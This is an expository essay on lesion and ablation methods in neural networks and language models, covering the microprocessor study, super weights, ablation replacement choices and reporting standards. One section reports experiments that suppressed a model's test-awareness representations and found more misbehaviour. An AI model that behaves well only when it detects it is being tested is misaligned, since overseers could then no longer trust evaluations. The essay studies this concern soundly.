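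Whether a lesioned network violates locality depends on what it means for a part to work "as before". Each surviving unit keeps its weights and applies the same rule to its inputs, so its output changes only because its inputs have changed. The network therefore satisfies locality if the term means only that damage leaves the rules of the other parts alone. Almost any connected system, including an old-fashioned diagram of boxes and one-way arrows, would violate a stricter definition that required the other parts to produce the same outputs. Nobody who drew such diagrams thought that a box could produce its normal output from bad input.

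So the weaker assumption still holds, but it is less useful for inferring function from a deficit. Damage to a one-way chain can affect only later stages, but when connections run in both directions it can affect almost any stage, and how much depends on details that a diagram leaves out. Farah and McClelland's diagram shows the visual and functional systems and the routes between them, but not why functional knowledge of living things should be impaired more than that of nonliving things.

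Other replies attacked the terms of the debate or the alternative that Farah proposed. Burton and Bruce (1994), in *Local representations without the locality assumption*, agreed that researchers should give up locality but denied that this commits them to distributed patterns. They pointed out that much recent work had already dropped the assumption without adopting the whole approach. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, complained that both sides had used "locality" and "modularity" interchangeably, and argued for a weak form of modularity. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) objected that the treatment was too imprecise for anyone to evaluate the claims, though they did not say that Farah was wrong. Their criticism is fair, because much depends on which of two readings of "as before" is meant.

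### Donkey Kong transistors

A computer chip is a useful test of lesion methods because engineers know what every part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors from photographs of the chip, accurately enough for the simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

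Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385, or 11 per cent of the total, stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only Donkey Kong, so by the usual reasoning they would be specialised for that game.

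But no part of the processor is for Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits that any program can use, such as circuits for adding binary numbers. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. A game needs it to add 12 and 4 (1100 + 0100 = 10000), but not to add 12 and 3 (1100 + 0011 = 1111). If only Donkey Kong makes an addition that needs this carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor is then necessary for Donkey Kong and, among these three games, specific to it, but a fourth game could easily need it too.

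Jonas and Kording blame the choice of behaviours as well as the method. A game uses nearly every kind of operation the processor has, so when it fails, it is hard to tell which operation has gone wrong. Lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single calculation. Most tests of language models are more like a game. A mathematics problem in words, for example, requires reading and remembering as well as calculating. Han and colleagues came closer to isolating one operation by using pairs of nearly identical problems.

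One objection is that the chip makes the lesion method look worse than it is. As the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes, the chip's designers did not set aside transistors for particular programs. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program stored in memory, which the experiment never damaged. A brain or a trained network stores much of what it has learned in its connections, so it could contain parts for particular tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find specialised parts where there are none, but not how often it does so in a brain or a language model.

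Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and more robust than the chip, and that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts. They consider the chip closer in scale to the nervous system of a tiny worm than to that of a mouse. But they expected the chip to be easier to understand than a brain, because it behaves the same way every time and has only one type of transistor. They accept that removing something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. Knowing where a function is would still be only a first step towards knowing how the system carries it out.

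### Parts that every task needs

Large language models also have parts like the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights reduced its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing and left it unable to write sensible text. They called it a super weight. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

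A researcher who tested this model only on grammar might wrongly conclude that the super weight is specific to grammar. Testing arithmetic as well would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show what the weight does. Yu and colleagues traced its effect to one enormous activation that appears early in the model and persists through later layers. Without the weight, the model gave far too much probability to very common words such as "the". When they restored the activation but not the weight, the model recovered only partly, so the weight must also have other effects.

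Mingjie Sun and colleagues had studied such activations in several models the same year. A few were up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones and hardly changed from one text to another. Setting them to zero destroyed the models' performance, but fixing them at their average values did almost no harm. The models therefore need these activations to be large but don't use them to carry information about the particular text.

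The likely explanation is that a head can't give zero attention to every token, because its shares of attention always add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to add often puts most of its attention on the first token, where the enormous activations usually are, and copies little of consequence from it. Removing those activations makes the head's attention spread to other tokens, and the head starts adding unwanted information to the residual stream. This resembles Gregory's howl, because the undamaged heads produce much of the disturbance.

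Newer designs support this explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, add a learned constant b to the formula that turns a head's score for a token, zᵢ, into that token's share of its attention, pᵢ:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^b + Σⱼ e^(zⱼ))

Without the term e^b, this is the ordinary formula, which gives each of four tokens scoring 0 a share of 25 per cent. With it, and with b set to 4, each gets 1.7 per cent, so the head can output almost nothing without needing a special token. In the same year, Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team added a gate that can turn down each head's output. Their models did slightly better than ordinary ones, gave much less attention to the first token and had much smaller extreme activations. A model can therefore depend on a part that language processing doesn't require.

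Models without such changes are still vulnerable. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling a few neurons can make even a model with 72 billion parameters collapse.

### Are selective units the important ones?

Researchers often choose which units to ablate by looking for ones that respond selectively, as with the language localisers. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, compared what units responded to with the effects of removing them. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's task of copying strings with some exceptions, then removed each network's 16 hidden units one at a time.

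In the network examined in detail, a unit's selectivity was a good guide to its role. Ten units responded to single digits of the input, and removing most of them mainly impaired ordinary strings. Three units responded to the exceptional strings, and removing any of these mainly impaired the exceptions. Three more had no interpretable pattern of responses, and removing them caused little or no harm.

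Inferring a unit's function from the deficit its removal caused was less reliable in another network, which judged logical arguments. Removing unit H6 caused 192 errors, all on arguments containing "not both", and removing unit H5 caused 192 errors, all on arguments containing "if". These deficits form a perfect double dissociation, but H5 responded to "not both" as well as to "if", so its deficit revealed only part of what it detected. Medler and colleagues concluded that a double dissociation requires some specialisation inside a network, but that the specialisation need not match the deficits.

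The type of unit also mattered. These networks used units that respond only when their total input falls within a narrow range. Removing a unit caused more errors the more its activity varied across the logic problems (R² = 0.81). Medler and colleagues took this variation as a sign of specialisation. With ordinary S-shaped units, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant (R² = 0.13). Variation is an imperfect measure of specialisation, because a unit that is on half the time and off the other half varies a lot without being very selective.

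Ari Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity was a poor guide to importance in much larger networks, which they had trained to recognise images. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average activity for its favourite class of image and m₂ is its average for all the others. A unit with an activity of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. When they ablated units one at a time, the highly selective ones were no more important to overall accuracy than the rest.

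Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one class, though. If a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes and removing its cat unit reduces accuracy on cats from 80 to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Bolei Zhou and colleagues checked individual classes later that year. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity hardly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it helps to predict which classes lose accuracy.

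Ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, since it may only have come to rely on them during training. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty for selectivity. One network became 2.5 times less selective without losing accuracy, and another improved slightly. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy. Image networks therefore don't need highly selective units to do well, even if some of those units matter for particular classes in a trained network.

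Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 supports much the same view. Jamaa and colleagues' localisers picked out units that were not especially important for the ability in question. The same was true of Honarmand and colleagues' localisers in some parts of the model. Han and colleagues got much clearer results by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. A unit's responses can still suggest what to test, but they can't replace the test.

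### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

AI developers have begun to use this kind of experiment in safety assessments. Anthropic released the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, a published account of the model's testing. The system card reported that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. It might have behaved well only for that reason, which would make the tests a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

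Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations related to this awareness, meaning patterns of activity that tend to appear when the model is dealing with an artificial or suspicious situation. They then suppressed these patterns while the model went through scenarios that gave it opportunities to misbehave. The basic operation is to subtract a pattern v from the model's internal activity h:

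h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the suppression. There were two comparisons, one with the unmodified model and one with versions in which the researchers suppressed randomly chosen representations instead. The random ones matter because any large disturbance might make a model behave worse.

Suppressing some of the test-related representations made the model mention tests less and misbehave more than the random controls did, while suppressing others had little effect. Even when misbehaviour increased, it was generally no more common than in Anthropic's earlier models.

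This is good evidence that some of the representations contributed to the model's good behaviour in these scenarios, but weaker evidence that the model behaved well because it detected a test. Some of the representations concerned fake or suspicious content in general, and a model that no longer detects suspicious requests may help a fraudster whether or not it detects a test. If so, the suppression removed a safeguard that also works in ordinary use, and the tests were a better guide to ordinary behaviour than they seemed.

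The results also don't establish how often the released model will misbehave. The modified model is a different system, just as Gregory's radio was a different system after a component was removed, and the suppression may have left some awareness of tests intact.

One could separate the two explanations by suppressing the same representations while the model handles realistic requests, some harmful and some harmless, that it shows no sign of taking for tests. If the model became more willing to help with the harmful ones, the representations must do something besides recognising tests. If its behaviour changed only in scenarios it would normally take for tests, awareness of tests would be a much better explanation.

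## How much does the result depend on how the damage is done?

Early modellers mostly assumed that it made no difference whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise. Plaut and Shallice got much the same reading errors from all three, and Bullinaria and Chater attributed the differences between five kinds of damage to chance. Most later modellers tried only one kind. Guest and colleagues found five kinds in use in their survey, but could see no consistent match between the disorder and the kind of damage.

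A modeller can treat the choice of damage as a programming detail only if different kinds produce similar results. Otherwise, the kind of damage is part of the explanation, and different kinds might even represent different diseases.

### One network, two diseases

In 2007 Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues attributed the different symptoms of two diseases that affect similar parts of the brain to the kind of damage each causes. People with semantic dementia gradually lose knowledge of all kinds of things, whereas people who have had herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, often lose more knowledge of living things than of artefacts.

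The researchers used the hub-and-spoke model, a network in which separate groups of units for a thing's name, its appearance and verbal facts about it connect to a central hub. When they cut connections, the network became equally bad at naming animals and artefacts, as happens in semantic dementia. When they added noise to the weights, it became worse at naming animals than artefacts, as happens after encephalitis. They proposed that cutting connections "dims" the network's attractors while noise distorts them, and that distortion harms the naming of animals more because animals are so similar to one another.

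Guest and colleagues tried to reproduce this. They could not get the original training patterns, so they used two substitutes, each describing 48 things by 216 features. Set A came with a public version of the model's software. They generated Set B using the probability of each feature for each category, given in a 2004 paper on the model. In both sets, animals were more alike than artefacts and had more features. They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each severity. They then gave each damaged network the visual features of a thing and checked whether it produced the right name. The table shows which category was more impaired.

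| Damage | Trained on Set A | Trained on Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No significant difference | Artefacts |
| Noise on weights | Animals | Animals, by a smaller margin |
| Removing hub units | Animals, slightly | Artefacts, slightly |
| Scaling weights | Animals | Artefacts |

Set A gave the 2007 result. With Set B, cutting connections harmed artefacts more than animals, the opposite of the usual pattern after encephalitis. To check whether Set B was a fluke, the researchers generated 19 more sets the same way. Cutting connections again generally did more harm to artefacts, and noise did more harm to animals. The average differences after removing units or scaling weights were small compared with the variation between sets, so the reversal is well supported only for cut connections.

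The networks had the same design and training procedure, so the reversal came from the training data. Guest and colleagues traced it to the number of features. Animals had about 42 features each in Set A and 36 in Set B, while artefacts had nearly the same number in both. When they changed Set B so that its animals had about as many features as those in Set A, the networks behaved as if they had learned Set A.

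Some patients lose more knowledge of artefacts than of animals. The model could explain these patients too if their experience before the illness resembled Set B, but without independent evidence about that experience, the model could fit either deficit and would be very hard to refute.

There was also evidence against the idea of dimming. About half of the trained network's weights were negative, so cutting connections at random removed inhibition about as often as excitation. Multiplying every weight by a factor below 1 is closer to dimming, but it affected the two categories unequally with both training sets. The kind of damage also mattered in a simpler network that had no feedback and therefore no attractors to dim or distort.

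This shows that the result of the 2007 simulations depended on more than the network's design and the kind of damage. It doesn't show that the simulations were wrong, because neither substitute was the original training set. Lambon Ralph's group has since proposed a different account of the two diseases, based on damage to different pathways and on relearning.

### Making coffee and tea

The second network that Guest and colleagues tested simulates making hot drinks. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut built it in 2004 to model everyday sequences of actions. At each step, the network receives a description of what a simulated eye is looking at and what a simulated hand is holding, and it selects an action, such as picking up a spoon. "Context" units store the hidden layer's previous activity, which helps the network track its place in the sequence. Botvinick and Plaut added noise to these units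 and compared the network's errors with those of patients who muddle everyday tasks, often after damage to the frontal lobes.

Guest's team trained 12 copies of a rebuilt version and applied all five kinds of damage. Four of the five kinds gave the same results. After mild damage, the network mostly left out or inserted whole stages of the task, such as adding cream, and it usually went wrong where one stage ended and the next began. After severe damage, it also muddled the actions within a stage. The fifth kind, scaling the weights, caused no errors until the scaling factor fell below a threshold, which was 0.88 for coffee and 0.49 for tea. Below that threshold, the network just left out stages.

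The training data also affected which errors appeared. Mild damage mostly caused omissions in coffee-making and insertions in tea-making. The network had learned only these two drinks, and only coffee included cream. If it lost its place while making coffee, it could continue as though making tea and leave out the cream, while the reverse mistake could add cream to tea. Botvinick and Plaut had counted the many omissions as a similarity to patients. Guest and colleagues point out that a network trained on more tasks would have more stages that could intrude, so insertions might become more common than omissions.

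The kind of damage mattered in one network but hardly at all in the other. The researchers suggest that it matters when groups of training items differ statistically, as animals and artefacts do in their number of features. This hypothesis is based on two networks, but it gives modellers a reason to vary the training data as well as the damage before they attribute a deficit to the network's design.

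When a result depends on how the damage is done, it is also risky to match a disease to a kind of damage by analogy. Lichtheim 2 cut connections to represent white matter damage and added noise to weights to represent grey matter damage, but did not check whether its results depended on this choice. Some choices are well justified. If a patient gives the same wrong answer every time they see a picture, noise on the weights is a better model than noise on the activity, because the weight noise stays the same from one trial to the next.

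### What goes in the missing head's place?

Retraining a large language model on different data is rarely practical. Researchers who ablate part of one still have to choose what replaces that part, and the replacement can itself depend on data.

Suppose an attention head writes two numbers to the residual stream. The first is 5 on every text, and a later layer has learned to subtract it. The second is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if singular. For "The keys on the cabinet", the head writes (5, 1). The rest of the model favours "are" over "is" by 1 point, and the head adds twice its second number, so the margin for "are" is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

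| Replacement | Output used | Margin for "are" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 3 |
| Mean, over as many singular as plural sentences | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Resample, from another plural sentence | (5, 1) | 3 |
| Resample, from a singular sentence | (5, −1) | −1 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | 1, less any harm from losing the 5 |

Mean ablation measures how well the model does without this head's information about the subject. Resample ablation measures how well it does with information about another sentence's subject, which is right half the time. Zero ablation removes both the information and the constant 5. A researcher who counted only correct answers would conclude from mean ablation that the head is unnecessary, because the model still answers "are". Resampling from singular sentences would make the model fail every time.

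Each method can create an off-distribution state, an internal state unlike any that occurred in training. After zero ablation, the later layer subtracts 5 from a number that no longer includes that 5. After mean ablation, the second number is 0, which this head never writes. After resampling from a singular sentence, the head's output is normal, but the rest of the stream still indicates that the subject is "keys", a combination that never occurred in training.

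Setting activations to zero can give misleading results. The models that Mingjie Sun and colleagues studied depend on the size of certain enormous activations, so a researcher who zeroed these would greatly overestimate how much information they carry about a particular text.

### The least harmful replacement

An ablation can lower performance in two ways, according to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It can delete information that the model was using, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Someone measuring a part's importance normally wants to know only about the deletion. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the part's output with the constant that does the least harm:

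a* = argminₐ E_{x∼D} L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal prediction for text x, and M(x, a) is its prediction with the part's output fixed at a. L measures how much the two predictions differ, and E averages this difference over the texts in test set D. The researchers start a at the part's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen without regard to the current text can do less harm on average than the best constant. A resampled output, for instance, is drawn at random from many possible values, so its expected harm is an average over those values and can't be lower than the harm done by the best constant. The best constant also contains no information about the current text, so Li and Janson attribute any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

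"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 per cent as much harm as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods comes from the replacement values disrupting the rest of the model.

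The components' order of importance also changed with the ablation method. The baseline for comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a closely matched sentence, here one with different names. The rank correlation with this baseline was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, so these figures measure agreement between methods rather than accuracy. Still, a list of the most important components made with zero ablation would differ noticeably from one made with counterfactual ablation.

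The noise used in work on factual recall had a similar effect, making recall look more spread out across layers. Researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore one group of layers and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. With noise as the corruption, no group of five attention layers in GPT-2 XL restored more than 20 per cent at the last word of the prompt, and many restored a little. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, one group restored 43 per cent, and groups in the middle of the model restored about 2 per cent instead of 7.

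The best constant depends on the test set, however. In the keys example, it would be about (5, 0) for a balanced set of sentences. If every test sentence had a plural subject, it would be (5, 1), which is what the head already writes, so the head would appear to do nothing. Mean ablation has the same weakness if the researcher averages over those sentences. The choice of texts can therefore determine whether a part looks important, much as the choice of training patterns determined which category the hub-and-spoke network lost.

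### Does the method change the circuit?

The choice of replacement also matters when researchers ablate thousands of connections at once to find a circuit. With circuits of 1,000 connections for the Mary-and-John task, Li and Janson found that optimal ablation gave 32 per cent less error than counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent less than mean ablation and 88 per cent less than resample ablation. Part of the advantage over mean and resample ablation follows from the method, because the researchers fit the replacement constants to minimise the error. The advantage over counterfactual ablation is more informative, since a replacement taken from a matched sentence can still contain useful information about the original.

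The choice of method also affected how good the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand appeared to be. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less error, so the published one looked nearly as good as possible. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had about 85 per cent less error than the published one. The researchers count this in favour of optimal ablation, reasoning that people who had studied the task so carefully had probably found the important parts. That is plausible, but it assumes that the published circuit is about right.

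Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuits on a common benchmark. To score a method, they used it to build circuits ranging from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and measured how far each was from reproducing the model's behaviour. A score of 0 means the circuits matched the model at every size. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. For this model, the score is the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for one fast way of estimating each connection's importance.

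| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual ablation found the best circuits in all three tests on ordinary models, by a wide margin in GPT-2 small. But Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual ablation to score every circuit, and they note that this favours circuits found in the same way. On the model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on any ablation, counterfactual ablation came last of the three methods. The gap is small and comes from a single model, so it doesn't prove that mean ablation is better. But it suggests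 that the large gap in GPT-2 small is due more to using the same ablation for search and scoring than to counterfactual ablation being better at finding the true mechanism.

The matched sentence also helps define the task. If the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes selecting the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. So two circuits found with different matched sentences can differ without either being wrong.

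Sometimes the method of damage makes little difference, as in Han and colleagues' work on four domains. A result that holds with zero, mean and matched replacements is much less likely to be a by-product of one kind of off-distribution state.

### How well do the controls work?

Roll and colleagues checked the effects of their method more thoroughly than most in their 2026 study of aphasia-like symptoms. Their main experiment used only one random selection of weights for each partial lesion. In further checks, mostly on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, they varied that selection, the value that replaced the weights and the rule for choosing the next token.

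The researchers replaced the damaged weights with the average of the whole matrix instead of zero. The difference between lesions to attention and to feed-forward layers stayed similar, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the average weight is so close to zero that the replacements were only about 0.2 per cent as large as the original weights, so this was almost the same lesion as setting them to zero. When the researchers used the average of each row or column, which differs more from zero, the similarity fell to about 0.4. The results therefore depend on the replacement value more than the first comparison suggests.

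The random choice of which weights to zero also had a large effect. The researchers set 75 per cent of the weights to zero and compared features of the text such as its length and repetitiveness. Lesions to attention and feed-forward matrices differed by 2.51 on average, while lesions to the same matrix with different random seeds differed by 2.42. The gap was clearer when another language model scored the symptoms in a smaller sample, at 0.173 against 0.135. A single partial lesion therefore reveals little about which kind of matrix was damaged. The main finding is more secure than this suggests, because it averages over many layers and five models, and because the difference was about twice as large when the researchers zeroed every weight in a matrix, which involves no random choice.

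They also tried 25 combinations of settings for choosing the next token. In 24 of them, lesions to one feed-forward matrix, the gate, made answers stray from the topic more often than lesions to the attention key matrix did. In the other, both did so equally often. But with random sampling and a penalty for repetition, the symptoms caused by attention key lesions changed almost completely, while those caused by feed-forward lesions stayed fairly similar.

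These controls are good practice because they could have overturned the result and the paper reports the ones that weakened it. The checks on larger models were much less thorough. In a 3-billion-parameter model, damage to the gate matrix in one early layer lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 52.5 points, while damage to two other matrices had little effect. The 7-billion-parameter model showed symptoms only after damage to several layers at once. Gate lesions at 25 per cent severity then caused repetitive loops in 41 per cent of answers, compared with 2 per cent for attention key lesions.

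Neither of the two larger models was tested with the full set of lesions and symptoms. Whether problems with meaning still come from earlier layers than problems with fluency in larger models, and whether the seven matrices differ in the same ways, remains untested. Both larger models were from the Qwen family, which the main study did not include, so any difference from its results could come from the model family instead of the size.

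### What a report on a lesion needs to state

Readers need results at several severities, because a deficit can be selective at one severity and not at another. In the drinks network, multiplying the weights by 0.7 would spoil the coffee and leave the tea perfect, while multiplying them by 0.4 would spoil both. A researcher who tried only 0.7 might wrongly conclude that the network has a mechanism specific to coffee.

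Lesioning the same percentage of different components can also remove very different numbers of weights. Zeroing the attention key matrices in the first 13 layers of the Gemma model removes 3.8 million weights, while zeroing the gate matrices in the same layers removes 103.5 million. Roll and colleagues therefore paired attention and feed-forward lesions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount. The symptom profiles in these pairs still differed by a median of 28 percentage points. Because individual lesions vary so much, this figure would be more informative if compared with the difference between two equally strong attention lesions.

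If chance decides which weights or units to remove, the report has to give the number of random lesions and how much their results varied. Suppose lesions with the same settings give scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of n lesions then has a standard error of

10 / √n

which is 10 points for one lesion, about 3 for ten and 1 for a hundred. The number of separately trained networks is a different figure, and, as with Hinton and Shallice's food words, no number of extra lesions can make up for having only one. If a researcher instead replaces the output of one named head with its mean, chance plays no part in the lesion, and only the variation between test texts matters.

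The size of the removed part affects what a null result means, as the 7-billion-parameter model shows. It also affects how far results from single ablations generalise to larger ones. Mueller and colleagues expected to find the best circuits by ablating each connection individually and measuring the exact effect. In Qwen-2.5 on the Mary-and-John task, this method scored 0.49, much worse than the 0.15 from the fast estimate. The slow method used fewer examples, which may explain the gap, but the effects of removing connections one at a time may also not predict well what happens when many are removed together.

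Test prompts are the easiest item to leave out and among the most important. Roll and colleagues list all 20 of their prompts and report that the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions went in the same general direction on 18. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether a deficit reflects damage to an ability or just a few odd questions.

Readers can't interpret a result unless they know exactly which part was removed, what replaced it, and which prompts and scoring rule were used. For mean, resample and optimal ablation, they also need to know which texts supplied the replacement. Readers also need the severity if the damage is partial, and the number of lesions if they are random. A report that names the model and the part precisely doesn't need to list the part's size separately, but any random control should match that size.

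Publishing the code helps but isn't enough to make an experiment exactly repeatable. Guest and colleagues had the software for the hub-and-spoke model but could not repeat the 2007 experiment exactly because they lacked its training patterns. Even Roll's team did not record the random seeds for the partial lesions in their main experiment, so nobody can recreate those lesions exactly, although the models' answers are available.

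An adequate report of damage to a single attention head can be short. In an invented example, researchers replace the output of one named head in GPT-2 small with its average over 1,000 sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. They then test the model on 500 new sentences of the same form, which they publish. The average margin for the correct verb falls from 3.0 to 1.0, while ablating the other 143 heads in the same way, one at a time, lowers it by 0.1 on average.
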